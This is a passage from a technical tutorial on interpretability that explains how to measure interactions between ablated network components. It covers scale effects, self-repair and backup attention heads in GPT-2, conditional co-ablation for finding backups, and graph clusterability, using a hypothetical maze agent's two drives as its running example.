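Treating A and B as large groups of components takes only a few ablations, but there can still be higher-order terms between groups. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) divided heads from the same GPT-2 circuit into three groups and, after accounting for the three pairwise terms, found a three-way term of 0.319 logits under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

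In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a check that needs less computation, which is to ablate a whole set of components together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. If the two differ, the set contains an interaction, but the check doesn't show where. If they match, either there are no interactions or the positive and negative ones cancel out. They also point out that anyone who leaves interactions unmeasured is assuming they are zero.

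#### Shapley values as a summary

Another option is to condense all the terms into one number per component. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, is a rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues adapted it to lesion experiments in the 2000s, with components as the players and the network's performance as the winnings. A component's value is the improvement it brings when the experimenter adds it back to a fully ablated network, averaged over every order in which the components could return. For two components this comes to

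value of A = E(A) + ½ I(A,B)

The two overlapping channels each get 5 + 25 = 30 points, which add up to the joint damage of 60. With more components, the rule splits each interaction term equally among the components in it.

Calculating the values exactly still requires ablating every subset, so researchers estimate them from a sample of ablations. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) introduced an adaptive sampling method. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extended the analysis from a single performance score to many outputs. In a maze, this would allow researchers to calculate separate values for cheese-seeking and corner-seeking.

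A Shapley value can show that a component matters even when ablating it alone does little. But a channel that has no backup, and whose removal alone lowers performance by 30 points, also gets a value of 30. A test of separability needs to distinguish components that back each other up from those that don't, and the Shapley value alone can't do this.

### Why zero interaction does not show two drives

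A and B can belong to the same drive even if they do not interact, because the effects of ablating two parts of one drive can add. For example, two channels might both serve cheese-seeking, one by detecting cheese in the left half of the maze and the other by detecting it in the right half. Ablating both would then reduce cheese-seeking by about the sum of the two separate reductions.

The invented numbers below show four possible cases. Each cell gives the effect of ablating A, then B, then both:

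| Case | Cheese-seeking | Interaction | Corner-seeking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate drives | 50, 0, 50 | 0 | 0, 45, 45 | 0 |
| Two parts of the cheese drive | 20, 25, 45 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two parts that both drives share | 25, 20, 45 | 0 | 20, 25, 45 | 0 |
| Separate drives with a hidden backup | 50, 0, 75 | +25 | 0, 45, 45 | 0 |

The top three cases have no interaction on either behaviour, and only the single ablations distinguish them. In the bottom case, the single ablations show the same perfect double dissociation as in the top case, but the joint ablation shows that B supports cheese-seeking when A is missing. An engineer who ablated A to remove the cheese drive would leave 25 points of it in place, supported by B, which had seemed to affect only corner-seeking.

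Evidence that two drives are functionally independent must include both selective effects from removing each component alone and near-zero interactions. The interaction must be measured separately for each behaviour. If A and B interact by +25 on cheese-seeking and −25 on corner-seeking, a score that adds the two behaviours together would show no interaction.

### The choice of scale

Even clean measurements can give conflicting answers, because the size and sign of an interaction depend on the units of the score. Suppose that at a decision square the cheese drive adds 2 to the logit difference between the cheese move and the corner move, and the corner drive subtracts 1. If these are the only two available moves, the four runs look like this:

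| Network | Logit difference | Probability of the cheese move | Odds of the cheese move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.731 | 2.72 |
| Without the cheese drive | −1 | 0.269 | 0.37 |
| Without the corner drive | 2 | 0.881 | 7.39 |
| Without either | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

The interaction in the same four networks can be zero, negative or positive, depending on the scale used for the score. On the logit scale, the ablation effects are 2 for the cheese drive, −1 for the corner drive and 1 for both together. The two separate effects sum to the joint effect, so the interaction is 0. On the probability scale, the effects are 0.462, −0.150 and 0.231, and the interaction is 0.231 − 0.462 + 0.150, or about −0.08. On the odds scale, where the score is the probability of the cheese move divided by the probability of the corner move, the interaction is about +4.04.

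The changes in probability do not add because the curve that converts logits into probabilities is steepest near an even choice and flattens towards 0 and 1. Removing the corner drive always adds one logit. In the intact network, that raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, but in the network without the cheese drive, it raises it from 0.269 to 0.500. The corner drive therefore seems to matter more when the cheese drive is missing, although its effect on the logit is the same.

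The flattening of probability near 1 can also make two components look like backups for each other. If the intact logit difference is 8 and each component contributes 3, ablating either one lowers the probability by less than 0.01, while ablating both lowers it by about 0.12. Accuracy has the same problem, because an answer stays correct until the margin falls to zero. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ablated pairs of units in a small digit classifier to look for redundancy. Ablating pairs lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their single effects. The units may have held redundant information, but units with additive effects on the margin could produce the same result.

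Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment that tests people after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, with correct answers falling more steeply in one condition. This result doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the experimenter observes only the probability of a correct answer. Depending on the curve that links this probability to the quality of the stored information, the difference in forgetting could persist, vanish or reverse.

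Loftus showed that one kind of interaction, the crossover, survives any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. In a crossover, the direction of one variable's effect depends on the other variable. For ablations, removing B lowers the score when A is present and raises it when A is absent, or the reverse. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), in *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions*, call such interactions nonremovable and all others removable. The maze example is removable, because removing the corner drive always favours the cheese move and removing the cheese drive always disfavours it.

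Loftus also noted that the difficulty disappears when the exact curve is known, since the experimenter can convert the scores and analyse the underlying quantity. The curve is usually known for a network's choice between moves. A fixed formula converts logits to probabilities after every component has acted, so an interaction created by that formula gives no information about how the components relate. Logit differences are therefore the better default. No such formula exists for a score like the share of mazes in which the network reaches the cheese, which depends on a long series of moves. A modest interaction in such a score is weak evidence unless it crosses over or also appears in the logits.

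### The interaction inside a single ablation

Interaction also affects experiments that ablate only one component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show this for activation patching, a form of resample ablation that uses two matched inputs. The clean input calls for the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input differs in some relevant detail. An experimenter can run the network on the clean input and replace a component's activation with the one from the corrupted input, which removes that component's contribution. The experimenter can also run the network on the corrupted input and restore the component's clean activation.

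The two measurements can differ widely. Take the two overlapping cheese channels from earlier and suppose that nothing else in the network responds to the cheese. Removing A from the intact network costs 5 points. Restoring A to a network that has lost both channels gains 55. The difference is 50, the interaction between A and B. In general, with R for the rest of the network that carries information around A,

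effect of removing A = effect of restoring A − I(A,R)

(Vaidvanathan and colleagues give the interaction term the opposite sign.) In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each head and MLP block, so this term can arise for any of them. An ordinary ablation effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing as well as on the component removed.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several language models twice, by the effect of removing them and by the effect of restoring them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. On a grammar task where the two inputs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation in the smallest version of GPT-2 was 0.996. On tasks with larger differences between the inputs, it was about 0.5. On one task in GPT-2 XL it was 0.10, so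 an experimenter looking for the most important heads would get almost unrelated lists from two reasonable methods.

#### What controls its size

The similarity of the inputs matters because of a limit on the size of the interaction:

|I(A,R)| ≤ ‖δ_A‖ × ‖δ_R‖ × K

Here δ_A is the change in A's output between the two inputs, δ_R is the change in what the rest of the network carries past A, and the double bars denote length. K is the greatest curvature of the score, as a function of the activations, in the region between the four runs. If the later layers respond linearly throughout that region, K and the interaction are both zero, however far the activations move. Even if the later layers respond nonlinearly, the interaction can be small when either change is small.

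Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives a related formula for edits to two different layers. Let S(*s*,*t*) be the score after removing a fraction *s* of A's contribution and a fraction *t* of B's. Then

I(A,B) = − ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²S / ∂*s* ∂*t*) d*s* d*t*

The derivative inside the integral measures how much removing slightly more of A changes the effect of removing slightly more of B. The formula adds up these changes along the path from the intact network to the doubly ablated one.

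For example, suppose the score is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. Removing either one, or both, lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Halving either activation lowers the score by 0.5, and halving both lowers it by 0.75, so the interaction is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. When the curvature is constant, as it is here, halving the strength of both ablations quarters the interaction.

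A near-zero interaction is weak evidence that two components are independent unless the ablations were strong enough to reveal an interaction. If an experimenter replaces a cheese channel's activation with one from a maze where the cheese is only one square from its original position, the interaction may be tiny even if the channel depends heavily on others. Using an activation from a maze with the cheese at the opposite end is a harder test, but it may also put the network in a less familiar state.

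The sizes of the single effects do not determine the sign of the interaction either. Khemais explains that the sign depends on how much of the first component's missing signal reaches the second, and on how the second responds to that change. Ablating the components one at a time reveals neither. In one of the three cases Khemais checked in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interaction did not have the same sign as the sum of the two single effects. Three cases are too few to test a rule, but Khemais's explanation gives a reason not to expect a simple one.

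Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from written programs, storing each variable in its own set of directions. In 99 of them, every interaction between a component and the rest of the network was practically zero. Tests that work well on such models may therefore fail on trained ones.

### Interactions in trained networks

#### Comparing years in GPT-2

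The Greater-Than task provides one of the clearest examples. GPT-2 receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a number above 32. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored the model by the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others. They ablated early MLP blocks by replacing each block's output with its average over sentences in which the starting year ended in 01.

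Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so their interaction is positive. Earlier researchers had described these blocks largely as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it. A pure chain should give negative interactions, and MLP 0 interacted negatively with each of the next three blocks, by between −0.286 and −0.391. The positive interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 2 suggests that MLP 2 also does some of the same work as MLP 1. MLP 2 interacted positively with MLP 3 too, by 0.134.

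These results are unusually solid for a test of this kind. The score is a difference of logits, the estimates come from 1,000 pairs of inputs, and the interaction for each of the six pairs of blocks kept its sign when the replacement activations came from individual sentences instead of an average. The results include both positive and negative interactions within a single narrow behaviour. Two components may belong to one mechanism whether their interaction is strong or zero.

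#### Two harmless rows in a DNA model

Much larger interactions are possible. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of DNA sequences. Each component was a single row of an MLP block's output weight matrix. They measured loss, the model's average prediction error, so a positive effect here is a rise in loss.

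Tzanakakis and colleagues found that setting one row in layer 9 to zero raised the loss by 0.0218, and setting another row in the same layer to zero raised it by 0.0064. Setting both to zero raised it by 2.0400. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, was +2.0118, about 70 times that sum. When they only halved the rows, the interaction was +0.0528, about a thirty-eighth as large. With constant curvature, it would have been a quarter as large, so most of the interaction arises only as the ablation approaches full strength.

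That leaves some doubt about what the large number means. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can make a model fail in a way that mild damage does not predict. The interaction is also formally removable by rescaling the loss, because ablating either row always raises the loss. But the new scale would have to treat the rise from 0.0218 to 2.0400 as no larger than the rise from 0 to 0.0064, and it is hard to think of a reason to use such a scale.

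The interaction also helps predict new results. In a further experiment, Tzanakakis and colleagues measured 118 combinations of ten rows, including the two above. They fitted one model with a fixed effect for each row and another that added a term for each of the 45 pairs, then tested both on 20 combinations left out of the fitting. Under full ablation, the model with pair terms explained 79% of the variation in the damage, compared with 58% for the additive model. With halved rows, the figures were 89% and 52%. The pair from layer 9 received the largest pair term at both strengths, although the fitted data did not include the direct test of that pair alone. Researchers can therefore manage the explosion of terms by measuring a sample of combinations, assuming that only low-order interactions matter, and checking that assumption on combinations left out of the fitting.

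#### Opposite signs in one layer

The same researchers found a stranger pattern in the language model SmolLM2-1.7B. In layer 7, ablating row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, row 161 by 287.2% and row 749 by only 2.2%. The pairs behaved as follows:

| Rows ablated | Sum of separate rises (%) | Joint rise (%) | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
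| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

Removing row 749 almost completely undoes the damage from removing row 161. Removing row 749 slightly harms the intact model but greatly helps the model that lacks row 161, so the interaction is a crossover, which no order-preserving change of scale could eliminate. Since a programming mistake in restoring the weights could produce the same numbers, Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical values. They do not propose a mechanism. A large loss after one ablation therefore does not always mean that the ablated component supplied something the model needs. Here, much of the damage seems to come from what row 749 does when row 161 is missing.

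#### Pairs of neurons that mostly add

The effects of removing other components come much closer to adding up. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons that control how language models refuse harmful requests, and scored the models by the difference between the average logits of refusing and complying words. They ablated pairs of the most important neurons (184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B) and measured the interactions on 16 prompts.

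Individual pairs did interact, but not consistently. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues compared the sum of the pair interactions with how far the single-neuron effects fell short. If the interactions were a stable part of the mechanism, the two quantities should have risen and fallen together, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18. They conclude that the interactions are noise and that adding up single effects is a reasonable first approximation for these neurons.

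They also argue that the effects of ablating neurons in the same layer must add exactly, because the neurons all read the same input and ablating one leaves the activations of the others unchanged. The premise is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the later layers respond linearly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the departure from additivity averaged 6.4% of the joint effect for neurons in the same layer and 25.9% for neurons in different layers. Sharing a layer therefore seems to reduce interactions but not rule them out. The rows in DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 interacted strongly within one layer.

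In two other models, the apparent departures from additivity were around 100% of the joint effect, but only because the effects were too small to measure reliably. Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. If each of the four scores has an independent random error of size *e*, a single ablation effect has an error of about 1.4*e* and an interaction has an error of 2*e*, so matching the precision of a single effect takes twice as many mazes. Using the same mazes in all four runs helps because differences in their difficulty cancel. A report that two components do not interact should give the range of interaction sizes consistent with the data, since the test may have been too small to detect an interaction.

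Liu and colleagues' result also applies only to the neurons they selected, which they ranked by each neuron's estimated individual contribution. This ranking tends to leave out components that do little until something else fails. The two rows in DNABERT-2 would probably have ranked low, since ablating either one alone barely changed the loss.

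## Backup components and self-repair

Some components do little until another component fails, and then take over part of its work. Researchers call this self-repair when it makes up for an ablation. Single ablations miss both components, because the backup compensates when the main component is ablated, and the main component still works when the backup is ablated. The best-documented example comes from a small language model that has to choose between two names.

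### Eleven heads that supply a name

GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, eight of which are backups. Of the other 18, nine detect that John's name occurs twice, four inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and three name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The last two, called negative name movers, lower the probability of the names they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.

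Wang and colleagues came across the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the margin (the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one) fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the margin and kept the eight with the most influence. Four of these behaved much like name movers. The other four varied, and one even copied the repeated name.

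*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the test with zero ablation on sentences built from a single template, where the intact margin was 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects. If we treat the two groups as components, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The damage from ablating the backups rises from 0.30 when the name movers are intact to 1.02 when they are ablated too.

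The same experiment recorded each head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output adds to the margin, excluding its influence on later components. In the intact model, the name movers together added 2.52 and the backups 0.57, while the other 133 heads subtracted 0.77. After the name movers were removed, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads 1.16, so the documented backups supplied only about half of the compensation.

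Some of the rest probably came from the negative name movers, which had less to suppress. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the stronger of the two raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model, but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. A network can therefore compensate for lost components by reducing opposition to an output as well as by adding support for it.

### The Hydra effect and other kinds of compensation

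In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a certain player plays, and ablated whole attention layers. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

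McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Backups can therefore arise without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as their cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can cope.

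To measure self-repair for a single head, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two changes:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one word and exceed the head's direct contribution on another, so that ablating the head raised the right word's logit. An average over many inputs can therefore hide cases where the network did not recover at all.

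Some of this repair happens without backup components. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller number amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rescaling factor is 1.02. The logit then falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation caused amplification on every word tested, while resample ablation did so on about 91% of words, so the choice of replacement affects how much repair an experiment measures.

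Compensation can also happen without any damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The cancellation grows with the size of that contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which would make the ablation's effect look smaller. This can't explain the backups in the name circuit, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

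A component with a small ablation effect may be irrelevant, later layers may cancel or rescale its contribution, or a backup component may take over the behaviour when it is removed. Finding the backup takes a different experiment.

### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a search that starts from a known primary set, which here is the three name movers, and treats the other 141 heads as candidates:

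1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of every possible next token.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

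In symbols, the score for a candidate *u* and a primary set *P* is

growth(*u*) = V(*u*, with *P* removed) − V(*u*, with *P* present)

V is the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, averaged over the prompts. Each token is weighted by its probability in the intact model. Variance is a sensible measure because it is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Computing V also doesn't require knowing the right answer.

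The search takes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 runs over the prompts. Pairing every candidate with every name mover separately would take about twice as many and would miss interactions among three or more heads. Ablating the primary set as a block captures the combined effect of all its interactions with the candidate.

#### Why scores from the intact network can fail

The case for removing the primary set rests on a simple proof. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Let *b* be the activation of a backup and *n* the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1 in the intact network. Suppose the output is

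output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

In the intact network, *q* is 1, so the output is 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating the backup does not change the output, and neither does ablating the irrelevant component, which does not appear in the formula. The two also have the same activation, and a slight change to either has no effect on the output. Any score based on these measurements must be the same for both.

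Without the primary set, *q* is 0 and the output equals *b*. Ablating the backup now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

The proof covers only scores computed for each component separately, and scores that compare components can do better. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, which worked almost as well as the full method. However, components that are active together may have different functions, so such evidence is better for suggesting candidates than for confirming them.

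### Testing the method on known backups

One suitable score for the ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best method that scored heads individually in the intact model used gradients to estimate each head's importance and scored 0.665, while ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers, without subtracting its effect before the removal, scored 0.758, because this also gives high ranks to heads that were already important before the removal.

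Despite its score of 0.941, the method placed only four of the eight documented backups among its eight top-ranked heads, and about six among its top 20. The eight labels are also an imperfect standard, since Wang and colleagues found those heads by ablating the name movers, much as the new method does. As a check, the researchers built a second list of five likely backups from measurements of the intact model alone. The method scored 0.983 on this list, while single ablation scored 0.444.

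#### Removing the wrong heads

To test whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would expose the same backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers on damage to the margin, total change in the output, and depth in the network. They then ran the method with each of these sets as the primary set. On two groups of new prompts, the average scores for finding the documented backups were 0.397 and 0.405, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the true name movers. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, and damage of similar size elsewhere does not reveal them.

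The method is less sensitive to missing heads in the primary set than to unrelated ones. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. Rescaling does not explain the result, because holding the normalisation factors at their intact values raised the score to 0.983.

#### Freezing a backup instead of ablating it

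Ablating a backup removes its whole contribution, including any it already made in the intact network. To isolate its response to the damage, an experimenter can ablate the primary set and hold the backup's output at its value in the intact network. Freezing the eight documented backups this way lowered the margin by a further 0.57, compared with 1.02 for ablating the backups. Roughly half of the backups' contribution after the loss of the name movers is therefore added in response to that loss.

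Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered the margin by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, though the effect varied widely between sets. So the method finds heads that contribute to the repair, even though half of its top eight are not on the documented list.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four groups of GPT-2 heads, the researchers compared each candidate's growth with the repair that freezing it revealed. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. High growth is a reason to test a component further, for example by freezing it.

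### Interactions between groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions throughout the name circuit, replacing each ablated head's output with its output on a matched sentence containing three unrelated names. Their results show that ablating a single head is a poor measure of what that head can do. Restoring the strongest name mover's original output in a run on the unrelated sentence raised the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Ablating it in the intact run lowered the margin by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

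#### Heads that depend on one another

The four inhibition heads depend on information from the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had negative interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Negative interactions are expected in a chain and distinguish these heads from backups, whose effects grow when the other component is missing.

#### Two kinds of backup

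Some of the eight documented backups fit that description. Ablating head 2 in layer 10 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed, an interaction of +0.26. The effects of ablating two others grew by 0.10 and 0.07. A fourth, head 2 in layer 11, lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

Three other heads behaved differently, although Wang and colleagues had described them as similar to name movers. Restoring head 10 in layer 10 to the unrelated sentence produced a gain of 0.48, but removing it from the intact run produced a drop of only 0.11, which suggests that other components can cover for it. Yet removing all three name movers hardly changed the size of that drop. The same was true of the other two heads, whose interactions with the name movers were at most 0.02 in size. The name movers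 therefore don't explain why these three heads are partly redundant.

The label "backup" covers both heads that matter more after the loss of particular components and heads whose work merely overlaps with that of other components. Only the first kind can keep a behaviour going after an engineer removes the behaviour's main components. Measuring a head's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so an experimenter has to ablate the specific group of components that the head might be backing up.

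#### Why removing every head does less harm

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't explain the difference.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44, so they help the intact model. Ablating them after the circuit had been ablated raised the margin by 1.08, so they were then favouring the wrong name. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the interaction between the two groups. Because the effect changes sign (a crossover interaction), changing the scale could not remove the interaction.

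A drop of 3.68 is about the size of the intact margin, which Wang and colleagues measured as 3.56 on sentences of this kind. This makes sense because only attention heads can move information about Mary and John to the end of the sentence. When every head's output comes from a sentence about other people, the model has no information that favors either name, and the margin falls to about zero. When only the circuit's outputs are replaced, the remaining heads still carry some information about the two names, but they do a poor job of favoring the correct one.

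Removing one part can therefore do more harm than removing everything. A group of components can also promote a behaviour in the intact network and suppress it in a damaged one, so an engineer who removes a drive can't assume that the rest of the network will have no effect on the behaviour.

### What backups mean for two drives

Components that look irrelevant to cheese-seeking may take over once A, the set of main cheese-seeking components, is ablated. An engineer who ablates A could then see cheese-seeking fall by only a few points and conclude either that A was the wrong target or that the drive is spread across the whole network. Both conclusions could be wrong if A normally produces most of the cheese-seeking and one other component can replace it.

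The replacement may also serve both drives. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same heads act as replacements in different contexts. The invented numbers below show what a shared backup, C, would look like:

| Ablated | Loss of cheese-seeking | Loss of corner-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 60 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 55 |

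C's effect on cheese-seeking grows by 50 points when A is missing, and its effect on corner-seeking grows by 45 points when B is missing. The single ablations don't reveal this, because they show a small double dissociation between A and B, and C looks irrelevant. A and B also do not interact on either behaviour, so the two drives appear independent when C's interactions with them are not tested.

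These drives are still separable if the aim is only to remove one of them now. An engineer could ablate A and C to remove most of the cheese drive, and corner-seeking would be unaffected as long as B kept working. But corner-seeking would have lost its backup, so later damage to B would lower it by 55 points instead of 10. The drives are therefore not independent if the aim is to predict how the remaining one will respond to later changes.

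### Running the conditional test in both directions

In its original form, conditional co-ablation measures the size of the change across all outputs, so it doesn't show which behaviour changed or whether the component helped. To test two drives, the experimenter should score each behaviour separately and keep the sign of the effect.

It makes sense to start with the two main sets. The experimenter measures how much ablating B lowers cheese-seeking in the intact network and again with A gone, then how much ablating A lowers corner-seeking in the intact network and again with B gone. Each increase is the interaction between A and B on one behaviour. If the single ablations show a double dissociation, the possible outcomes are:

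| B's effect on cheese-seeking when A is missing | A's effect on corner-seeking when B is missing | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | No growth | Neither main set backs up the other drive |
| Grows | No growth | B backs up cheese-seeking |
| No growth | Grows | A backs up corner-seeking |
| Grows | Grows | Each set backs up the other drive, or both rely on a limited shared backup |

If backup runs in only one direction, only one of the two drives could be removed by itself. For example, if B backs up cheese-seeking but A does not back up corner-seeking, an engineer could remove the corner drive by ablating B, and cheese-seeking would still work through A. Removing the cheese drive completely would require ablating both A and B, which would also destroy corner-seeking.

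If ablating A increases the effect of ablating B, and vice versa, the two sets may back each other up, or they may share a backup, C. If C can support either drive but not both at once, ablating A and B together would do more harm than the separate ablations predict, even though neither set can do the other's job. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can repeat the four runs (neither set ablated, A only, B only, and both) with C ablated throughout. If C was responsible, the interaction between A and B should disappear.

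The same procedure then applies to every other component. For each candidate *u*, the experimenter calculates

growth on cheese-seeking = E₁(A and *u*) − E₁(A) − E₁(*u*)

growth on corner-seeking = E₂(B and *u*) − E₂(B) − E₂(*u*)

A candidate that grows on only one of these is probably a backup for that drive, and one that grows on both may be a shared backup. Negative growth suggests the candidate depended on the main set, as the inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect a repeated name.

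The effect of a component that the network needs for any sensible movement could also appear to grow on both drives, because a damaged network may be more sensitive to further damage in general. To help rule this out, the experimenter ablates matched wrong sets, which are other sets of components that lower cheese-seeking as much as A does, and checks whether the candidate's effect grows then too. A backup for A should respond much more to the loss of A than to the loss of these sets. Corner-seeking needs its own matched sets, because the controls for A don't measure general sensitivity after the loss of B. The experimenter then freezes the candidate at its output in the intact network to test whether its response causes the repair, and uses fresh mazes to guard against candidates that ranked highly by luck.

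If the effect of ablating another component doesn't grow after A is ablated, the result is harder to interpret. Ablating A may already reduce cheese-seeking to the level of random movement, in which case a further ablation can't lower it. Backups can also hide one another, like the three channels that could each do a job alone. If C and D can each replace A, only ablating A, C and D together would reveal them, so a thorough search has to ablate groups of candidates as well as single ones.

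## Clusterability: dividing the weight graph into groups

A thorough search for backups has to ablate components in groups, but a network has far too many possible groups to try them all. The network's weights might help us choose which ones to try. If two drives use separate components, we might expect the connections to be strong within each drive's components and weak between the two sets. Clusterability is how well a network's neurons divide into groups of this kind, so it measures structural rather than functional independence.

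### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a weight. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated each neuron as a node and each connection between neurons in adjacent layers as an edge. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so −0.8 counts the same as 0.8. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that links the two channels.

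Neurons in the same layer never share an edge, so any tightly connected group must span several layers. A drive that detects something and makes a move more likely in response would plausibly span several layers too.

### Two scores for a division

A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For a division into *k* groups, the normalised cut, or **n-cut**, is

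n-cut = Σ W(group, rest) / vol(group)

where W is the total weight of the edges that leave the group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leads outside it, so the n-cut divided by *k* is the average share. Lower is better. The division by volume prevents a trivial answer. As von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, minimising the crossing weight alone often just separates a single node from everything else. (Some papers, including *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which halves every score.)

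The other common score is **Q**, which Newman and Girvan (2004) introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* and Newman (2004), in *Analysis of weighted networks*, extended to weighted edges:

Q = Σ (*e* − *a*²)

Here *e* is the share of all edge weight that lies inside a group, and *a* is the group's share of the total volume. If edges joined nodes at random while every node kept its degree, about *a*² of the weight would fall inside the group. Q is therefore zero for a division no better than chance, and its maximum is 1. Newman suggests that values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good division.

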